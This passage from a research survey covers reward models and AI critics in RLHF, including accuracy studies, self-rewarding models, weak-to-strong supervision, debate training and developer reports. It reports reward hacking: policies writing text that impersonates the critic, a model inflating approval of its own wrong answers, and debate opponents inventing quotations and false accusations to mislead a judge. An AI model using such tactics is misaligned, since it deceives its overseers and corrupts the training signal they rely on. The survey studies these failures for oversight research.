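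If the critic mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The push on the excellent answer is then 0.020 and the push on the mediocre one is slightly negative, so the policy moves straight to the excellent answer. In this case, a critic that is wrong about the second-best answer trains the policy faster than a perfect critic does.

The same mechanism makes some errors more harmful than they look. A bad answer with a middling score can slow training even if the critic still scores the best answer higher. If an answer scores below the policy's average, its exact score makes little difference, because the policy generally moves away from it anyway.

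Shang and colleagues also proved that wrong scores for very improbable answers have a negligible effect, but the probability below which an error is harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. An odd answer that appears once in 10,000 samples may be rare enough to be harmless in a short run but not in a long one. The theorem is therefore consistent with the danger of a rare, overrated answer in a long GRPO run.

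Shang and colleagues showed a practical consequence for partial credit when they trained Qwen3 1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If the model found one constraint much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work.

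### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, directly measured the link between accuracy and results. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct.

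They used the reward models in two ways. One was PPO, with no penalty for drifting from the starting point. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers, the reward model picks one and no training takes place. For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible gain the imperfect reward model achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

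J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the imperfect and the true reward.

RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which understates it. More worryingly, they found that reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The correlation was also unreliable within particular subjects. For mathematics prompts, it was 0.61 with best-of-n but only 0.15 with PPO.

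In the simple case of independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy determines how much of a rise in the critic's score reflects a real improvement, which is about 10 percent at an accuracy of 60 percent, 50 percent at 75, and 90 percent at 90. The best-of-n results included clear exceptions to this pattern. With some combinations, true reward hardly declined under strong optimisation, while with others of similar accuracy it dropped noticeably. The reward models must therefore also have had more systematic faults, even though their training data differed only by random flips.

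The design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it normally is. All ten reward models came from the same starting model and differed mainly in random label noise, so a less accurate one was usually a noisier version of a more accurate one. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent comparisons would.

Accuracy predicts training results less well when the reward models have different origins. Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against each of 13 public reward models and compared the gains in true reward, again as measured by ArmoRM. The rank correlation between these gains and reward-model accuracy stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A modified measure, which ignores wrong rankings if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, usually predicted the results better, but its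 correlations also stayed below 0.4. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top models, where differences in score are small and other properties can outweigh them.

### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a 2019 language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of these reward models by stopping their training at different points.

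| Quality scored | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The best policies came from reward models in the middle of these ranges, for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5. The main weakness of this result is the evaluators, which were wrong on 22 to 30 percent of their own test examples and hardly more accurate than the best reward models in the comparison. If training with the most accurate reward model had produced a better policy, these evaluators might not have detected the improvement.

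The reward models also differed in more than accuracy. A reward model at an early stage of training may spread its scores differently from a later one, and reward variance affects how fast the policy learns. The best reward model for relevance gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one, which fits that explanation. The best one for completeness also gave more varied scores than its most accurate counterpart, but the best one for factuality gave less varied scores. The experiment gives a reason to try more than one reward model, but it is poor evidence for deliberately choosing a less accurate one, especially since Chen and colleagues tested only one reward-model design, on one dataset with 3,853 training examples.

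### A threshold for accuracy, and the importance of a match

*RewardBench 2* tested on a larger scale whether its scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. The study had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B after SFT. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose on seven tests of mathematics, knowledge, coding and other skills.

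The pattern was different for PPO. The study trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before this training, and DPO on the same preference data raised it to 60.3. Poor reward models led to worse results, but every reward model that suited the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark brought the policy to roughly the DPO level.

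For each reward model, the study reports the best checkpoint from runs with several settings, which leaves out any decline later in a run. Gao and colleagues found that better reward models have an advantage at that stage. The plateau therefore applies to developers who know when to stop training.

The most accurate reward models often failed because they did not match the policy. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored well on the benchmark but often improved the Tülu policy little or not at all, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu share a base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The study recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own policy rather than using the finished reward model.

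Accuracy is more useful for best-of-n than for PPO because the answers in best-of-n come from a fixed policy, and the reward model only has to rank the best one first. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. In PPO, the distances between scores also matter, and the policy moves towards answers that the benchmark may not contain.

### Recent comparisons with larger reward models

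*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of up to 72 billion parameters in full training runs of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model gave the best style-corrected results on Arena-Hard and about 3 percent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the 7B reward model. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the 72B model. The choice of reward model changed results on coding tests by less than 1 percent. RewardBench scores were a rough guide to reward-model quality, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy, and *Nemotron-Cascade* describes resistance to reward hacking as more important.

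A larger critic did not prevent the policy from getting worse in *R-Align* (2026), which compared two language models that judge answers in writing, Qwen3 14B and RRM 32B. The two performed about equally well on three benchmarks of human preference and judging ability. Each was then the critic for the same Qwen3 8B policy, under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with the 14B critic kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the one trained with the 32B critic collapsed.

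## Experiments with critics weaker than the model being trained

A developer training a small model can usually find a stronger one to use as the critic, but the developer of the strongest model can't. That developer has to use a copy of the policy, another model of similar ability, or a weaker one, and the policy may improve relative to the critic during training.

### A policy that grades its own answers

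In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model as both policy and critic, so that the critic would improve along with the policy. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This model, M1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2. M2 then wrote and graded the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

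| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without grading examples | not reported | 65.1% |
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement in judging came before the model began grading its own responses. Training on grading examples that Yuan and colleagues had filtered with human rankings raised its agreement with human judgments by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-grading added only 3.0 more.

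The win rates are not corrected for length, and M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's. Still, the researchers also found that later versions did better in a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts. The loop helped less with reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 percent with M1 to 57.7 percent with M3. Yuan and colleagues suggest that self-grading mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. The loop also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop each DPO run.

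### Why self-grading stalls

Yuan and colleagues stopped at M3 and expected the gains to level off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found one reason why they would. Over four rounds of self-grading with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, as measured by GPT-4o mini. Training had improved the policy's worst answers along with its best ones and made them more alike. The direction of a DPO update is

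$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

and this difference approaches zero as the two answers become more similar. Even a perfect critic can't teach much with such pairs.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast between chosen and rejected answers by taking rejected answers from the original SFT model and chosen answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead, whenever these gave a wider gap in scores. With about the same computation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.44 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69 percent for ordinary self-grading. The policy still did all the grading, so much of the stall seems to have come from the answers it was given to grade rather than from the critic. However, GPT-4o helped select the grading examples, so this critic had also learned something from a stronger model.

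### When a policy fools itself

A model's scores for its own work can also rise without its accuracy improving. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 4B solve GSM8K problems, judge its own solutions without seeing the correct answers, and train with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. The required format left little room for reasoning, so the policy initially solved only 21 percent of the problems. After training, the share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but its accuracy was still 20 percent. When Zhou based the reward on the correct answers instead, acceptance was not inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

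A short calculation shows when this is most dangerous. If a is the policy's accuracy, and FPR and FNR are again the critic's rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1-a$$

A policy that is usually right has little room to overrate its own answers. In the main experiment, the limit was 0.79 and the excess reached 0.74. In a run where the policy could reason and started with 84 percent accuracy, the excess was only 0.09. But developers also want to train their best models on problems those models usually get wrong, where the limit is high.

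A larger model from the same family didn't solve the problem. Qwen3 14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 57 percent of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77 percent afterwards.

Making the critic write down its own answer before assessing the policy's did help. On 128 test problems, Qwen3 4B then accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when Zhou just told it to recompute the solution. With this change, a wrong answer passes only if the critic makes the same mistake, so the critic can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself.

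This critic was the policy's equal only in having started from the same model. It could solve 93 percent of the problems on its own, while the policy, limited by the answer format, solved a fifth. On harder programming problems, Qwen3 1.7B became a worse critic when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. A frontier model judging answers to problems beyond its own ability would be in a similar position.

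### Majority votes

A policy can also reward itself without giving any verdicts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which the policy answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. This should work as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

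*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) scores each answer by the log-probability that the policy already gives it. If β is 1, the DPO objective makes each answer's new probability proportional to the square of its old one. A policy split 60 to 40 between two answers moves to 69 to 31 after one round and 96 to 4 after three. This makes the policy more reliable if the answer it initially favored is right, but otherwise reinforces the mistake.

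With longer training, a model's answers can even stop depending on the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5 3B was trained on majority votes for 846 steps. It then gave the final answer 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, although its reasoning had reached the correct result each time. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three Qwen models declined sharply when trained with majority voting, and that a method that also uses rephrased questions avoided this. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which training without labels works are still unsettled.

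### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual experiment for a supervisor that is weaker than its student. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which stood in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. With an extra term in the loss that encouraged it to trust its own confident predictions, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. They expressed such results as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

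$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the performance of the same student when it trains on correct labels.

The student in this experiment and the policies that Tao and Li trained with small critics all learned from fixed sets of labels. Much of the later research is about helping weak critics in reinforcement learning, where the policy can try new outputs and find ones that the critic misjudges.

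### Debate as an aid to labelling

One idea is to have a strong model point out the flaws in another strong model's answer. Debate researchers call the arguing model the "critic" and the deciding model the "judge". This report still uses "critic" for the model that decides, and calls the model that questions the answer the "opponent".

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes a weak critic's labels more accurate, but did not train a policy on those labels. A strong model first solves a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The same model then acts as the opponent, reading the solution and stating whether it agrees. After two rounds of argument, the weaker critic decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline closest to ordinary AI feedback,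 the critic sees only the solution. In the other baseline, the strong model defends its solution without an opponent.

The results are in macro-F1. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the critic's verdicts of one kind are right) and recall (how many cases of that kind it finds). Macro-F1 averages the score for correct solutions and the score for wrong ones, so it penalises a critic that approves everything. If 60 percent of solutions are correct, such a critic is right 60 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375. The table includes the mathematics problems that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

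| Task | Strong model / critic | Solution only | Solution and defence | Opponent's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
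| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate significantly outperformed the one-sided defence in five of the eight pairings. But in mathematics, hearing only the defence made every critic worse than seeing the solution alone. Against the solution-only baseline, debate gained 0.15 to 0.19 in three pairings and 0.05 in a fourth, and gpt-oss showed no gain in mathematics. Rounds of argument after the opponent's first statement added almost nothing. The gain also depended on the prompt, as simpler instructions reduced debate's advantage over the one-sided defence for Qwen on code from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

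In the original five pairings, debate helped when the opponent was better than the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the critic checked what the opponent claimed. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles, but it could use the objections of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5 percent. The gpt-oss critic was about as good as its opponent at classifying solutions, so it had little to gain. It also checked solutions less often when it had an opponent, in 16 to 31 percent of a sample of its correct verdicts, compared with 67 to 82 percent without one.

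Even the critics that benefited often just followed the opponent. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the opponent was right and 0.466 when the opponent was wrong. Some of that drop may reflect harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the critic mostly approved whatever the opponent concluded. This experiment did not reward the opponent for misleading the critic, but most proposals for training with debate would.

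### Reinforcement learning with an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy at Google DeepMind against a smaller critic that stayed fixed. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the critic was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The task was competition mathematics, with problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The critic solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

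For each problem, the policy writes a solution, and the same model in the role of opponent writes a short critique. The critic reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The policy's reward is r, the share of votes that the answer is correct, and the opponent's is 1 − r. Only the solution matters after training, and the opponent's critique is meant to make the reward more accurate. In the baseline, the critic judges the solution without a critique. Another run uses the known answers to set the reward.

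Kenton and colleagues tracked the critic with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here a is the share of the policy's answers that are right, q is the share that the critic accepts, and FPR and FNR are the critic's false positive and false negative rates. The MCC is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the critic accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. If the policy later learns to write more persuasively, the critic might accept 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92 and the critic's accuracy falls only from 84 to 74 percent, but the MCC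 drops to 0.29.

Without an opponent (the baseline), the critic's MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. With debate, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent. Kenton and colleagues calculate that debate recovered 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The original measure from Burns and colleagues starts instead from the critic's own accuracy, which was 66.7 percent. By that measure, the baseline recovered 56 percent of the gap at its peak and debate recovered 76 percent. A weaker critic could therefore take the policy well past the critic's own level even without debate, provided that training stopped in time, but a developer without the known answers would not know when to stop.

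Debate's advantage at the peak is only two points, based on three baseline runs and four debate runs. Some of its extra stability may come from slower training, because Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate and spent half of each batch on the opponent.

The policies in the baseline runs learned to impersonate the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of their solutions contained text written as if by the critic or another participant, and the critic's written assessments eventually shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Asking the critic to compare two solutions instead of judging one led to even faster reward hacking.

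### An extra rebuttal for a weaker critic

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the critic by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without an opponent, the policy learned to exploit this critic very quickly. Adding an opponent helped, and letting the policy answer the critique in a rebuttal helped more. With the rebuttal, the policy trained by the weakened critic was nearly as accurate as one trained by the standard critic with an ordinary debate. In preliminary tests, rebuttals had not helped the standard critic.

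The weakened critic's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate as the standard critic's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the level of MCC for keeping accuracy up. If so, tests run before training would not measure an important property of a critic.

The arguments were often dishonest. With the weakened critic, the opponent invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters, and the policy's rebuttals became aggressive in turn. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that without a length limit on its critiques, the opponent learned to fool the critic into rejecting good solutions, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but may also have kept the opponent from explaining subtle errors.

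It is unclear whether the opponent has to be trained. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and choosing those that a weaker critic rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection lowered accuracy, and adding an opponent prevented the decline. Selecting the opponent's most effective critiques made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed opponent was no better than none. Choosing the best of 20 solutions puts far less pressure on the critic than a long reinforcement learning run, so an untrained opponent may be enough for the former but not the latter. The Arcadia study's main analysis also covered only 28 questions.

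### Telling a weak critic from a strong policy

Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the handicapped critic can't establish their claim that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", because it lowered the critic's ability and widened the capability gap between critic and policy at the same time. A policy no stronger than a poor critic might exploit it just as easily.

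Some evidence suggests that the policy's strength matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught far fewer wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. Elasky and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four oversight games, in which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between the supervisor and the supervised system.

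More of the training evidence points to the critic's own ability than to the gap between critic and policy. Wang's arithmetic experiments compared the two explanations and found a clearer link to ability. One run paired a policy of 1.5 billion parameters with a smaller critic, Qwen3 0.6B, and the policy did not learn to fool it any sooner than it fooled a critic of its own size. But the small critic was a poor example of a weaker one, because it could solve almost as many problems as the policy and came from a different model family. Wang also cites an unpublished study by Raychev and colleagues (2025), which varied the sizes of both models in creative writing and found that the reward model's size mattered most.

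Zhou's results point in the opposite direction from the gap explanation, since the policy was much more accurate when it could reason, yet it fooled the critic less. But that run also used different questions and longer solutions, so the policy's ability was not the only change.

A cleaner experiment would train every one of several policies against every one of several critics. If C is the critic's ability, P the policy's ability and H the amount of reward hacking, the simplest model of the results is

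$$H = a + b\,C + c\,P$$

A better critic should reduce hacking, so b, the coefficient on the critic's ability, should be negative. If only the critic's ability matters, c, the coefficient on the policy's ability, is zero. If only the gap between the two matters, c equals −b, because strengthening the policy increases hacking as much as weakening the critic by the same amount. Kenton and colleagues used a single starting policy, so c can't be estimated from their results. Wang used two, which allows only a rough estimate.

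Four or five policies and as many critics from one model family would make a much better test, especially if some critics were clearly weaker than the policies. The policies could be checkpoints of a single model, which would differ in ability but have a similar style. Each policy would also need a run with known answers as the reward, to show how much it could have learned from a perfect critic. The word "precisely" in Kenton and colleagues' claim implies that hacking gets worse once the policy overtakes the critic, which is more specific than a steady effect of the gap between them. Testing this would require several pairings just above and just below the point where the two are equal. It would also require measuring both models' ability to solve the problems separately from the critic's ability to judge solutions.

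## What developers report about the critics they use

Developers preparing a model for release have limited time and money, so they seldom repeat an expensive training run to compare critics. Their technical reports are therefore good evidence of which critics they use, but usually weak evidence of how much the choice mattered. Two open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, come closest to being exceptions.

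### Five critics for Tülu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 turned Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters into assistants. Ai2 followed UltraFeedback's method for most of the preference data. Four models from a large pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers on the same four qualities. Like Zephyr's developers, Ai2 then paired the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

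To choose a critic, Ai2 had five models label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then ran DPO on each set of labels.

| Critic | Average of 12 tests | Precise instructions (IFEval) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

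The averages differ by at most 0.7 points. That may be more than noise, since the 8B model's average varied by only 0.3 points over five random seeds, but those seeds were for SFT, and DPO may vary more. The number of passes through the data mattered far more than the critic did. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, making one pass instead of three raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3.

The experiment's design probably kept the differences between critics small. UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different ability, so the best of four is often easy to recognise. Because the recipe picks the rejected answer at random from the lower-rated ones, two critics that agree on the best answer produce similar pairs even if they disagree about the rest. Ai2 also tested no critic that was clearly weak. The results suggest that a developer in 2024 could replace one strong critic with another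 with little loss in performance, but not that a small critic would have done as well. Ai2 chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast at processing large batches.

The source of the answers seems to have mattered more. Ai2's final data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. Ai2 suspects that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it. Including answers from the policy itself also helped.

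In the last stage of training, Ai2 used a program instead of a critic. For about 30,000 mathematics problems and precise instructions, the program compared the policy's answer with the known one or checked that it met the stated constraints. The policy received a reward of 10 if it passed and 0 if it didn't. Ai2 called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Preference pairs without a critic

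A year later, Ai2 built many of its preference pairs without having a model compare the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and an assistant that answers directly, Olmo 3 Instruct. For Think, Ai2 adopted the rule from the delta learning experiments, with Qwen3 32B writing every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. It did so partly because Tülu 3's method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models revealed their reasoning.

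An early version of the 7B policy averaged 70.3 on ten tests before this stage. DPO on the Qwen pairs raised the average to 72.9, while further SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5. Those answers came from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2, yet they helped only when paired with rejected answers. Ai2 suspects that imitating them hurt because the policy had already learned from better examples.

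The 32B version of Think improved too, although the model that wrote its chosen answers was no larger. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 75.8 to 81.9, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6. But the method doesn't help every policy. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the same two Qwen models changed the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by less than one point.

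For Instruct, Ai2 compared several sources of preference data on an early 7B policy. The table lists two of the nine tests separately, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and AlpacaEval 2.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
| Older data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 |
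| GPT-4.1 as critic, newer models writing the answers | 55.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen pairs, no critic | 57.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen pairs and GPT-labelled pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

Ai2 replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as the critic, and also replaced older answer-writing models with better ones. The policy's average score did not improve, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 12.3 points, while BIG-Bench Hard and several other scores fell. Because Ai2 made both changes together, it is impossible to tell which one caused these differences.

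Ai2's explanation is that the newer models all wrote such good answers that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. The next two rows support this, since adding weak writers and always rejecting the worst answer gained 2.0 points. Always rejecting the worst answer also relies more on the critic, which has to identify the worst answer as well as the best.

The last row is the best evidence in either recipe that adding a critic improves on the size rule alone. Adding GPT-labelled pairs to the Qwen pairs raised the average by 2.8 points. More than two thirds of that gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where neither kind of data alone had produced a score above 54. Ai2 found that repeating that test on the same model gives about 0.4 points of noise, so test noise doesn't explain the jump, though an unusually good training run might. On the other eight tests, the average gain was about one point.

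Length bias remained even without a critic. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-labelled pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. Larger models tend to write more, so the size rule favours length much as a biased critic does. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens for ordinary chat and longer conversations. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

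### A critic for the remaining tasks

In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think, programs grade answers to prompts that involve mathematics, code or precise instructions. Qwen3 32B is the critic for general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts. It scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Ai2 switched off the critic's reasoning mode.

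The critic seems to have helped prevent training on precise instructions from harming chat ability. When Ai2 trained a policy only on these instructions, the policy got better at following them but worse on AlpacaEval. Training on a mixture of all the tasks improved instruction following without the loss in chat ability. Ai2 credits the critic's scores for this, but the mixture also added mathematics and code, so the critic's own contribution is uncertain.

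Ai2 later extended the 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps. The score on IFBench, a harder test of precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and mathematics also improved. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell from 74.2 to 69.1, after starting at 78.6 before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found severe reward hacking in a long run like this one, against a critic that doesn't reason, so the decline is a reason to suspect it here. But most of the rewards were for other skills, and the policy may have lost some chat ability as it improved at those. Repeating the run with a stronger chat critic would help distinguish these explanations.

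Ai2 also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores in the GRPO formula, because the division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. The change should also make the critic less risky to use, since tiny differences between its scores no longer produce large updates.

### Models that grade themselves

The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses its own model, Kimi K2, as the critic for tasks without a checkable answer. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 compares its answers in pairs and ranks them using rubrics. Some rubrics describe the general qualities that Moonshot wants in an assistant, and others are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

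Moonshot trained K2 to judge responses during supervised fine-tuning, using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept retraining the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems with verifiable solutions. If the policy writes several solutions to an equation, for instance, the known answer shows which ones the critic should have preferred. This gives the critic outside information that it would not get from grading alone, and its training examples change along with the policy's writing.

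This works for subjective tasks only if skill at recognising correct solutions carries over to judging essays or advice. Moonshot argues that it does and reports improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. Norman and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because one of their judges matched human preferences well but was poor at identifying correct answers. Moonshot reports no comparison with a fixed critic, so other parts of the training could have produced the improvements.

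Moonshot used automatic checks wherever it could when training K2. The reward came from known answers in mathematics, science and logic, and from unit tests in programming. For complex instructions, a program checked requirements such as length, and a language model judged those that needed interpretation. Another check looked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Moonshot trained a separate model to find factual claims that the supplied text didn't support.

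The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends this system to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents. A program still supplies a reward where it can verify the result, but a generative reward model (a language model that assesses answers in words) also grades qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot uses several rubrics so that the policy can't specialise in satisfying one. This resembles a panel of critics, except that the same model may apply every rubric and bring the same blind spots to each.

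Moonshot also used an older and probably weaker model, K2, as a critic to check K2.5's answers to synthetic visual puzzles. K2 works only with text, so it presumably compared each answer with a stored solution. This is much easier than solving the puzzle, so a critic's weakness matters less when it is given the solution.

*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a later Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer at that scale has few stronger open models to use as critics, which probably makes self-critique more attractive.

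Other developers are also building critics that produce their own standards. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes the principles it scores by and works across many tasks. DeepSeek researchers developed it, but that doesn't establish that the company used it to train its released models.

### What closed laboratories disclose

Research papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe experiments with critics in detail, but they are a poor guide to how those companies train their products. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* described AI feedback for harmlessness in 2022, when policies and critics were far weaker than today's. At OpenAI, Gao et al. and Burns et al. trained models only for experiments, as did Kenton et al. at Google DeepMind in their 2026 study of debate training.

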